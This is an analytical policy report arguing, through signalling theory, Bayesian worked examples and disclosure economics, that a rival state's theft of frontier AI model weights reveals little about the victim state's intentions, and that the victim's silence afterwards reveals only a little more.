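# Why stolen AI model weights reveal nothing about the victim state's intentions

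## What a weight thief obtains, and what counts as a signal of intent

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments now treat these models as strategic assets. A rival state can get such a model because the owner hands it over or because the rival steals it, and it gains much the same capability either way. But a state that hands over a powerful model has made a choice, and the rival can ask why, which it can't do when the model was stolen. This report examines the claim that the rival therefore learns nothing from a theft about what it most wants to know, which is whether the owner would use a lead in AI with restraint or to subjugate others.

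Stolen weights reveal nothing about the victim state's intentions, even though theft narrows the gap between two states just as sharing does. One might hope that narrowing the gap would also ease mutual fear.

### What the thief gets, and what stays behind

A language model turns text into text through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over vast quantities of text, until the outputs are good. The finished model consists of the weights and a much shorter description of the order in which to apply them, called the architecture. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, estimates that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

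Developers spend nearly all the money before the weights file exists. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. A thief pays none of this. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a server's memory, describes them as a developer's accumulated investment in executable form, which a competitor can reuse at negligible marginal cost. US Senators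 Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies that stealing weights is more like stealing the finished product than stealing a blueprint, in a letter released in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

The thief also escapes the owner's supervision, because the owner can't monitor the thief or refuse the thief's requests as it can with customers. *AI Security Priorities* points out that many safeguards are in the weights themselves, and whoever holds the weights can remove those safeguards.

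Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief any computing power, and serving a whole economy or army takes far more of it than answering one question. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly sixteen times China's, and stealing weights does not change that ratio. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that its author calls hastily written, that a state such as Russia lacks the hardware even to sell access to a stolen model at a competitive price.

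The thief also does not get the people who built the model, or most of what they know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights from the techniques and design know-how behind them, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. The paper notes that access to weights can reveal some of this know-how. Banerjee thinks weights reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal papers.

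According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen model therefore loses value quickly, and the thief cannot derive its successor from the file. Banerjee raises one serious exception. A developer may keep a model in-house because it speeds up AI research, and a lagging state that stole that model could use it to build successors of its own.

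### Routes of theft and levels of protection

RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or using stolen passwords. Others involve tampering with suppliers' equipment, breaking into buildings, bribing or extorting employees, or planting new ones. RAND then grades defences by the attackers they can probably stop. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professionals who attack opportunistically. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most, and in 2024 RAND judged that achieving it was "currently not possible".

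That judgement may be out of date. But if no developer can keep out a determined great power, a successful theft is poor evidence that the owner left the weights unprotected. It is also poor evidence of the owner's intentions, since a restrained owner and a domineering one would both have lost the weights.

RAND also reports that most campaigns by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, so the owner of stolen weights may not know there is a theft to react to.

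### Distillation, stolen designs and open release

Journalists often group weight theft with three other ways a rival can obtain a capability, but these differ from theft in what the owner has chosen.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes it as a common technique that becomes adversarial when someone uses a company's outputs without authorisation to reproduce its model's capabilities. The copier obtains some of the capability but none of the weights. RAND still counts distillation among its 38 routes, because its study covers mimicry as well as copying, and American officials routinely call it theft. Distillation should be kept separate from weight theft because it runs through a service that the owner keeps open to customers. The owner can ban accounts, tighten identity checks, or route suspects to a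 weaker model without telling them. The last of these is among the measures in an American government advisory covered by Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An owner that knows about the distillation and does none of this may be practising tolerated leakage, meaning a deliberate choice not to prevent or punish the loss of a capability to a rival. Weight theft gives the owner far fewer such choices, since the thief needs only one successful copy.

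Someone who steals designs or algorithms gets the blueprint in the senators' comparison. The thief learns how to build a model but must still pay to train it. A jury convicted a former Google employee of this kind of theft in early 2026.

In an open release, by contrast, the owner publishes the weights for anyone to download. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that run Chinese models obtained this way. The owner chooses to release the weights, so a rival can in principle learn from that choice. But a company that gives its model to everyone may simply want customers, so a rival government can infer little about how it would itself be treated.

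### Has a state stolen a frontier model's weights?

No theft of AI model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2026. In September, Google's security analysts warned that hackers were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, but the warning does not establish that any weights were taken. In October, American agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes an alleged insider plot but does not mention copied weights. In November, two House committees accused Chinese developers of extracting American capabilities, but the alleged method was distillation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on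 Chinese AI models in US systems*.

RAND, though, counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of the weights of a model among the most capable of its time: Meta's in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Nobody has publicly tied either leak to a state. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from the autumn of 2026, Alper describes few known cases of stolen weights but many reports of distillation. The report covers letters in which Representative Ro Khanna asked five companies for data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally, so Congress apparently lacked complete data on such attempts.

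The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief also has reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee expects that openly using a stolen American model would harm the thief diplomatically, and suggests that a developer could plant a secret passphrase in its model to recognise it later. There is no documented case in which a state stole a frontier model and outsiders could observe what it then concluded about the owner, so the evidence has to come from theory, experiments and related cases.

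### Types and signals

Suppose a tenant wonders whether a new landlord will return her deposit. Only the landlord knows whether he is fair or greedy, which economists call his type. He may tell her that he always returns deposits, but a greedy landlord would say the same. When both types behave alike, they pool, and the behaviour is uninformative. Now suppose he offers to leave the money with an independent third party. A fair landlord gives up almost nothing, but a greedy one loses the chance to keep the deposit, so he will probably not offer. The types separate, and the tenant has good reason to trust a landlord who makes the offer. His offer is a costly signal, and its effect on her is reassurance.

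How much she should learn depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one type of landlord would do what she saw, divided by the probability that the other type would. If nine in ten fair landlords would make the offer but only one in ten grasping landlords would, the ratio is nine. If both types are equally likely to make it, the ratio is one and she learns nothing from the offer.

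Suppose instead that she takes the money out of his desk one night. She has her deposit back but no better idea than before whether he would have returned it.

Arms policy between states shows the same contrast. In 1982 the Soviet Union pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. A peaceful government could make that pledge, but so could an aggressive one that meant to break it. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to attack westward would have needed those divisions, so once the withdrawals began, the announcement was much stronger evidence of peaceful intent than the pledge had been.

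For states and AI, the types that matter here are restrained (would not use an AI lead to subjugate rivals) and domineering (would). CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down or breaks its word. It sorts them into four mechanisms:

- tying hands, for instance through public commitments to test models;
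- sunk costs, such as investment in testing facilities;
- instalment costs, which fall due later, as with continuing checks on the use of AI chips;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays at once but can offset over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

A sacrifice reassures other states only if it is harder for a domineering state to make than for a restrained one. Otherwise, both would make it, however large it is.

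All four mechanisms begin with an action by the sender, but in a theft it is the thief who acts, not the owner. A theft could still reveal something about the owner's intentions, since CSET also warns that not all signals are intentional, and people learn a good deal from behaviour that nobody meant as a message. The test is therefore whether a restrained owner would have been more or less likely to be robbed than a domineering one, whatever either meant to communicate.

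### Three claims in one

The statement that stolen weights reveal nothing about the owner's intentions runs together three claims, which need different evidence.

1. The theft itself is uninformative about the owner's restraint. This is the core of the matter, and it holds if both types guard their weights about equally well. It would fail if, say, domineering states protected their models much more tightly, or if something inside the stolen file betrayed what the owner wanted it for.

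2. A theft can worsen suspicion. Stealing is a choice on the thief's part, so the owner does learn something, and what it learns is unlikely to be flattering. The owner may then lock down its laboratories or impose sanctions, and the thief may take these measures for hostility even though a restrained owner would adopt them too. *AI Security Priorities* expects weight theft to worsen racing between states, though it offers this as a judgement and not as a finding.

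3. A muted response, meaning silence, delay or a mild reaction, may or may not be informative. A victim may stay quiet because it bears the thief no ill will. It may equally be ignorant of the theft, embarrassed by it, or busy planning a reply. With AI there is the further difficulty that a company holds the weights while a government conducts foreign policy. Banks and Grassley asked each of the nine companies whether it had any policy of notifying the government of a suspected theft, and a state cannot be showing forbearance about a loss that nobody has reported to it.

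Signalling theory can show what a rational rival should conclude under stated assumptions, so it is the main support for the first claim and the best guide to the exceptions in the third. It cannot show whether real governments reason that way. Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence on that question, because an experimenter can hold an outcome fixed and vary only whether the other player chose it, but the players are individuals with small sums at stake. Technical studies of weights address one weak point in the first claim, which is that the file may carry traces of its owner's purposes.

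Historical cases involve real states and high stakes. The Soviet copying of an American bomber and of the atomic bomb, and the cases in which victims knew of a theft and said little, can show whether suspicion grew and how rivals interpreted silence. But there are few such cases, and in each one much else was happening between the two governments. The American response to the taking of AI capabilities since 2023 is the closest in subject but the least direct evidence, because it concerns distillation and trade secrets. It can inform the second and third claims by analogy, but it can hardly test the first.

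## Why a theft is not a signal in the theory of signalling

An employer hiring a stranger has the same problem as the tenant with her new landlord, because every applicant has a reason to say they are capable. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an employer can still learn from what applicants do. Political scientists later applied the same reasoning to states.

### Costs that only one type would pay

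In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others, who are more able, are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the more able workers y/2 and the less able workers y. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. A more able worker who gets 1.5 units keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 he would earn without it. A less able worker would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he doesn't get the education. Employers can therefore tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

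The sorting breaks down if the requirement is too easy to meet. Suppose half the workers are more able, and employers pay the average value of 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Both groups then do better with the education, so everyone gets it and employers learn nothing, although everyone has borne its cost. Spence concluded that a signal can separate the types only if it costs them different amounts, and that even this may not be enough. This matters for theft because a robbed state has lost something expensive, but the size of the loss alone doesn't reveal its intentions. Similarly, losing a wallet doesn't show that a man is generous, even though it leaves him as much poorer as if he had given the money to charity.

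*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) brought costly signals into the study of foreign policy. It analysed two of the four mechanisms that CSET lists, tying hands and sunk costs, and in its model leaders never bluff with either. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) derived the other two by observing that signalling costs differ in when the signaller incurs them and in whether they depend on what the signaller does later. In Quek's experiments on all four, low-cost signals were mostly no more credible than costless ones, but reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low.

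The theory closest to the case of a state with an AI lead concerns reassurance. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how a state that wants to cooperate can convince a rival that it isn't pretending. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In a 2005 book, he defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

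Suppose a restrained owner values lasting cooperation with its rival at 10, while a domineering owner, which would rather exploit the rival, values it at only 4. If a gift that the giver values at 6 would secure that cooperation, only the restrained owner will make it, so the rival can infer that the giver is restrained. Both types would make a gift worth 3, so the rival would learn nothing from it, and neither would make one worth 12. Kydd discussed Gorbachev's policy towards the West in these terms. A theft does not test the owner in this way, because the owner does not choose whether to run the risk.

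An unchosen event can still be informative. Spence distinguished signals, which are characteristics that people can change, from indices, which they can't. He borrowed both terms from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Age and past record are indices, and an employer can learn from an index if it correlates with productivity.

A theft is closer to an index than to a signal, since the owner doesn't decide whether it happens. The owner can decide, within limits, how well to guard the model, but Spence noted that a characteristic people could change still works as an index if changing it isn't worthwhile for them. Security good enough to stop the most capable states may be an example, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

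### From probabilities to beliefs

Bayes' rule gives the belief that a rational observer should hold after seeing an event E. With R for restrained and D for domineering, it is:

P(R | E) = P(R) × P(E | R) ÷ [P(R) × P(E | R) + P(D) × P(E | D)]

Here P(R) is the rival's belief, before the event, that the owner is restrained, and P(E | R) is the probability of the event if the owner is in fact restrained. Dividing this expression by the matching one for D gives a simpler version in terms of odds:

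P(R | E) ÷ P(D | E) = [P(R) ÷ P(D)] × [P(E | R) ÷ P(E | D)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. A rival thinks the owner is equally likely to be restrained or domineering, so its belief in restraint is 0.50 and the odds are 1. It expects a restrained owner to share a powerful model with probability 0.6 and a domineering one with probability 0.1. If the owner shares, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6, so the odds rise to 6 and the belief to 6/7, or 0.86. If the rival sees that the owner could have shared and didn't, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9 and the belief falls to 0.31.

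Suppose the rival then steals the model, with the same chance of success against either type of owner, say 0.3, and ignore anything it might learn from the file itself. The ratio is 1, so the rival's belief in the owner's restraint stays at 0.31, where it fell when the owner declined to share. If the owner had given the rival the same model, that belief would be 0.86.

A rival that steals before the owner has decided whether to share keeps its belief at 0.50, but the theft also makes a later offer to share poor evidence of the owner's intentions. An owner gives up little by sharing a model its rival already has, so a domineering owner that knew of the theft might offer it as readily as a restrained one.

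Spence's employers learn such probabilities from experience. They hire people, see how productive they are, and revise their expectations until these fit the facts. A rival government cannot do the same, because no government has watched a series of restrained and domineering owners decide whether to share their most powerful models. Spence also showed that a mistaken belief about a choice that nobody makes can persist, because no data contradict it. Two advisers to the rival government could therefore honestly disagree about how much a gift would prove, but if both thought the two types equally easy to rob, they would agree that the theft reveals nothing about which type the owner is.

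### When one type is easier to rob

The assumption of equal success could plausibly fail in either direction. A restrained owner might guard its models less closely because it has no plans that a theft would ruin, or more closely because it worries about who else could get them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that all states have an interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, and they count the tension between security and productivity among the hard problems of protecting AI models. A domineering owner in a hurry might put productivity first.

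The table starts from the belief of 0.31 and shows what a rational thief should conclude under four invented assumptions.

| Assumption | Success against a restrained owner | Success against a domineering owner | Belief in restraint after a theft | Belief in restraint after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types guard equally well | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Restrained owners guard less | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
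| Restrained owners guard more | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| The thief nearly always succeeds | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

A successful theft is mild evidence that the owner is restrained if restrained owners guard their weights less (a likelihood ratio of 2), and evidence against it if they guard them more (a ratio of one half). If the thief nearly always succeeds, a theft hardly changes the belief about the owner.

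A thief rarely knows which of these assumptions holds. To find out, it would have to compare how well restrained and domineering states protect their models, but the states' types are what it is trying to discover. It has seen only one owner's defences, and only at the point where it got in. Suppose it thinks restrained owners are equally likely to guard their models less or more than domineering ones, with the success rates in the table. Its average chance of success is then 0.3 against either type, so its belief that the owner is restrained stays at 0.31. Even if it thinks restrained owners are three times as likely to guard less as to guard more, that belief rises only to 0.38.

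A company usually decides how its model weights are protected, and its security budget has more to do with its finances and its managers than with what a president would do with an AI lead. A rival may overlook this and mistake the company's carelessness for government policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military researchers who treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

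Even very weak security, which seems the best case for learning something, is only slight evidence of the owner's intentions. The owner may be tolerating leakage because it doesn't mind its rival catching up, but it may also be negligent, which is common and is no evidence of what the government wants. Suppose negligence leaves the weights badly guarded with probability 0.3 under either type, and a restrained owner has a further 0.1 chance of leaving them badly guarded on purpose. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.3, and the thief's belief that the owner is restrained rises from 0.31 to just 0.37. The owner could provide much stronger evidence by letting the rival know that the weak security was deliberate, but it would then be making a gift and would lose the deniability that may have made a leak attractive.

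### How a theft makes suspicion worse

The owner can learn more about the thief's intentions from the theft than the thief can learn about the owner's, because the thief chose to steal. Suppose the owner initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be merely frightened or seeking domination, and expects a frightened state to steal with probability 0.6 and a domineering one with probability 0.9. When it discovers the theft, the probability it assigns to the rival being merely frightened falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The fall is modest because a frightened state also has good reason to steal.

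A real owner may react more strongly, because an intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to damage them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to consider covert operations that degrade a rival's training runs. An owner that finds an intruder can't easily tell whether he came to copy the model or to prepare for sabotage.

The owner then tightens secrecy and retaliates, perhaps with sanctions or indictments. A restrained owner has good reasons to do this, such as deterring the next theft and keeping the model from spreading to third parties. If restrained owners respond in this way with probability 0.7 and domineering ones with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 7/9, and the thief's belief in the owner's restraint falls from 0.31 to 0.26. (An owner that held back would be providing different evidence, if it knew of the theft at all.)

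With these numbers, a rational thief becomes only slightly more suspicious. Misjudging how a restrained owner would behave can do much more damage. A government that sees its theft as self-defence may expect a restrained owner to understand this, and so put the chance that such an owner would retaliate at 0.3 instead of 0.7. It will then mistake an ordinary response for strong evidence of hostility, and its belief that the owner is restrained will fall to 0.13.

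Counting the same evidence several times has a similar effect. Five separate measures, each with a ratio of 7/9, would lower the belief from 0.31 to 0.11. But a government that has decided on a hard line may impose sanctions, cancel scientific visits and restrict foreign staff as parts of one policy. An alarmed observer may treat each announcement as further proof, although a careful one would count the policy only once.

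Tighter secrecy also makes the damage harder to repair. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries would struggle to verify promises about what American AI systems can or will do, especially if American developers keep parts of their work secret to avoid helping those adversaries build better systems. A theft gives developers another reason for secrecy, so a restrained owner may find it harder to prove its restraint after the theft than before.

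### Would a gift be better evidence?

Patell and Guest give a reason to doubt the assumption in the example above that domineering owners rarely share. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to secure whatever outcomes it prefers, indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may not be possible, but argue that if it is, a state can't demonstrate restraint by sinking costs.

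Their reasoning depends on what each type would gain from reassuring its rivals. A state on its way to a decisive advantage wants its adversaries to stay calm, because they might otherwise attack before it gets there. Both restrained and aggressive states benefit from this calm, but an aggressive state gains more because it also gets the chance to dominate its adversaries afterwards. A sunk cost doesn't reduce the appeal of dominating them. An aggressive state will therefore pay any sunk cost that a restrained state would pay, then wait until it has the advantage.

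In the earlier example of gifts, this means that a domineering owner might value its rival's cooperation at 15 instead of 4, because it needs that cooperation only until it is strong enough to do without it. It would then copy every gift that a restrained owner finds worth making, and Kydd's condition for reassurance would fail. If domineering owners share with probability 0.5, instead of 0.1 as in the example, a gift raises the rival's belief in restraint from 0.50 to only 0.55.

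Patell and Guest add two problems that would remain even if the gift were sincere. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state's behaviour today may be a poor guide to how it would act once nobody could resist it. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that its intentions may change, either because its government is replaced or because the prospect of dominance alters what its leaders want. Suppose a restrained government has a one in five chance of giving way to a domineering one before its lead becomes decisive. A rival that puts the probability that the government is restrained at 0.86 after a gift should then put the probability that it will still be restrained when its lead is decisive at only 0.69.

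How far this objection weakens the gift as a signal depends on what the owner gives away. A state that hands over last year's model and keeps a far better one has only sunk a cost, so the objection applies in full. A domineering owner would find it harder to copy a gift that closed the gap, because the owner would be giving up the dominance it was waiting for. Patell and Guest treat deliberately preserving a balance of capabilities as a separate strategy from restraint, and their argument about sunk costs doesn't cover it.

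Patell and Guest are also more hopeful about cases in which adversaries are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would abuse one. Such an adversary needs only enough confidence in American restraint not to start a preventive war, rather than proof. For the hardest cases, they prefer costs that a state recovers by behaving well. They suggest, for example, that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise. The United States would have to choose to do this, too.

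Sharing can also be a plain bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a technology race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

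Stafford and Trager explain why paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail. A laggard that receives a single large payment can take the money and keep racing. The leader would stop making regular payments once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard, foreseeing this, would refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep it.

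The leader in this model doesn't need goodwill to share. In the basic version, each side can see what the other does, and the leader shares because the bargain serves its interests. A domineering leader might accept the same terms, and the laggard would then learn about the leader's incentives but very little about its type. A rival that receives an AI model in exchange for something should therefore be slower to infer restraint than one that receives it for nothing.

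These arguments narrow the contrast between a gift and a theft by making the gift weaker evidence of the giver's intentions. They give no reason to think that the thief learns more than it seemed to.

### A smaller gap without more trust

Some people who write about AI policy see an advantage in weak security. They argue that if the loser of an AI race can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a brief lead and losing is less of a disaster, so both sides have less reason to race. Better protection would, in their view, raise the stakes again. A few add that when both sides leak, each can see what the other is building, which might make it easier to agree on formal verification. The argument rests on incentives and has no test case, but it deserves a serious answer because the fear it addresses is real.

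Hendrycks and colleagues describe that fear in a state facing a rival's monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work. They expect such a state to consider sabotage or attacks on data centres. As precedents for preventive thinking, they cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and the American government, which considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They say such competition arises from the need for security, not from a desire to dominate. A state can therefore fear a rival without having decided that the rival is malicious.

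The rival's expected harm is the probability that the owner is domineering multiplied by the harm a domineering owner could do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this harm is 100 while the owner has a large lead and 20 once the gap has narrowed. Before the theft, the rival's belief in restraint is 0.31, so the probability of domination is 0.69 and the expected harm is 69. The theft narrows the gap and cuts the expected harm to about 14. If the owner retaliates and the belief in restraint falls to 0.26, the expected harm rises only to about 15, so the rival is still much safer than before the theft, even though it trusts the owner less.

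Leakage may well calm a race for a time. Judging by Stafford and Trager's model, it could even lead to an agreement. They find that when the rewards of winning are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A theft might bring a distant laggard close enough for the leader to want a deal. It might also prevent a deal, either by closing the gap so far that neither side would settle for second place or by giving the thief what the leader would have offered in exchange for an agreement. A domineering owner that expects its lead to leak away also has a reason to use that lead quickly.

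The calm also depends on how long the gap stays narrow. A stolen model soon becomes outdated, and the thief gets no chips with it, so the gap may narrow less than the model's quality would suggest. Once the owner has a much better successor that the rival can't steal, the potential harm returns to 100. Expected harm after the theft and the retaliation is then 74, compared with 69 before the theft. If the owner had shared the first model voluntarily, and the gift had been as informative as the original example assumed, expected harm would be 14.

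## When silence after a theft is informative in theory

An owner that discovers a theft chooses how to respond, and may choose to do nothing. The thief can learn from the response because, unlike the theft, it is the owner's choice. The thief wants to know whether the owner is tolerant or intolerant. An owner is intolerant if it minds the thief having the capability so much that it would punish the theft, and tolerant otherwise.

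Silence is harder to interpret than sanctions or indictments, because the thief has to work out what the owner would have done if it had known of the theft and objected. Economists have studied similar problems since about 1980, mostly involving sellers and company managers rather than governments.

### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and buyers know that he knows. He can say nothing or be vague, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because if it held three apples, he could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box labeled "at least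 six" holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said so. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

Economists call this result unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) derives it from a model in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything hidden is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by hiding nothing.

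The audience needs to know less for this reasoning than for Spence's theory of signalling. Spence's employers need experience of how education and productivity go together, whereas Grossman's buyers need to know only what the seller wants and knows. This would make the reasoning easier for a thief to use, since a thief has no record of earlier owners to learn from.

A robbed state can prove that it noticed the theft, for instance by publishing the intruder's tools and the dates of the copying, but it can't prove in the same way that it doesn't mind. Unravelling therefore applies to what the owner knows and how it could respond. What silence implies depends on how owners want to appear, but it isn't good evidence of goodwill in either of two cases. If every owner wants to look alert and ready to retaliate, one with a strong response will announce it, and a thief that knows the owner has noticed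 will take silence as a sign of weakness. If owners want to look tolerant instead, one that had noticed the theft and held back would let the thief know, so silence would count against tolerance.

### Hiding among the uninformed

Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and he did not explore the case where the buyer can't. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about facts that would move the share price but not the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the manager knows anything. As Kolb and Zhou (2026) summarise the result in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, a sender with bad evidence can withhold it and appear to have none.

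The apple seller shows how much difference this makes. Suppose he may not have counted the apples and can't prove that he hasn't. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's analysis, and their condition for the seller's behaviour, when speaking costs nothing, is:

q × (μ − t) = (1 − q) × ∫₀ᵗ F(x) dx

Here q is the probability that the seller hasn't counted, μ is the average number of apples in a box, and F(x) is the probability that a box holds x apples or fewer. A seller who has counted keeps quiet if he has fewer than t apples. If a box is equally likely to hold any number up to 100 and q is 0.4, t is about 39. Out of 100 sellers, 40 haven't counted, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. Another 23 have counted fewer than 39 and keep quiet. The silent sellers' boxes average 39 apples, so buyers pay for 39, and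 no seller with fewer has a reason to speak. If q falls to 0.1, buyers treat a silent seller's box as holding about 24 apples, and if q is zero they treat it as empty, as in Grossman's example.

A robbed owner may well not know about the theft. Discovering it may take years, so silence in the first months is very weak evidence of anything. The owner also has to know whom to accuse. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) points out that attackers can fake digital evidence, and that investigators often can't tell whether hackers are working for a government or for themselves. From here on, "detecting" a theft means both noticing it and tracing it to the thief.

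### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Even an owner that has detected the theft may stay silent for reasons unrelated to tolerance. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats all such reasons as a cost of speaking, which the speaker knows and the audience can only estimate. Dye's uninformed manager is the special case in which this cost is infinite. The model also allows the cost to be related to what the audience wants to know. The thief therefore has to ask which reasons for silence tolerant and intolerant owners share.

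| Reason for silence | Tolerant owner | Intolerant owner |
|---|---|---|
| It has not detected the theft | Yes | Yes |
| An accusation would expose a spy, an intercept or a method of detection | Yes | Yes, and more so if it hopes to use the source against the thief |
| The loss is embarrassing | Yes | Yes |
| It is negotiating with the thief about something else | Yes | Yes |
| It has no good reply and would look weak | Rarely, since it wants no reply | Yes |
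| It is preparing covert retaliation | No | Yes |
| It accepts espionage as normal, perhaps because it spies too | Yes | Yes, since it can resent a loss and still think spying fair |
| It doesn't mind the rival having the capability | Yes | No |

During Venona, the secret decryption of Soviet cables, American officials kept quiet about some Soviet espionage to avoid revealing that they could read the cables. When an AI model is stolen, the company that lost it is often the one embarrassed, and may therefore not tell its government.

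Edwards and colleagues add that a painful punishment risks escalation, and that retaliating in kind may legitimise a practice the victim condemns. The United States, for example, maintains that economic espionage is illegitimate, so it may be reluctant to punish China by stealing Chinese industrial secrets. They also observe that a victim that can soon carry out its own attack loses less by staying silent now.

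A victim may keep quiet because it feels secure. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while restaurants rated somewhat lower disclosed theirs to stand out from worse ones. An owner with a much better model in reserve may likewise see no need to protest the theft of an older one.

### How much a thief can learn from silence

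In an example with invented numbers, the thief starts out believing that the owner is tolerant with probability 0.20. It thinks either type of owner would detect the theft with probability 0.6. After detection, a tolerant owner stays silent with probability 0.8 rather than 1, because pressure at home might force it to protest. An intolerant owner stays silent with probability 0.3, for reasons such as protecting a source.

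An owner that hasn't detected the theft is always silent, so the probabilities of silence are:

P(silence | tolerant) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88

P(silence | intolerant) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so silence raises the thief's belief that the owner is tolerant from 0.20 to about 0.28. If the thief knows that the owner detected the theft, it can rule out the possibility that the owner is silent because it never noticed. The ratio is then 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, and the belief rises to 0.40.

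Silence is therefore informative in this example, but even in the better case the owner is more likely to be intolerant than tolerant. The thief would learn more from a protest. Only 20% of tolerant owners protest after detecting a theft, compared with 70% of intolerant ones, so a protest would lower the thief's estimate of the chance that the owner is tolerant to 7%.

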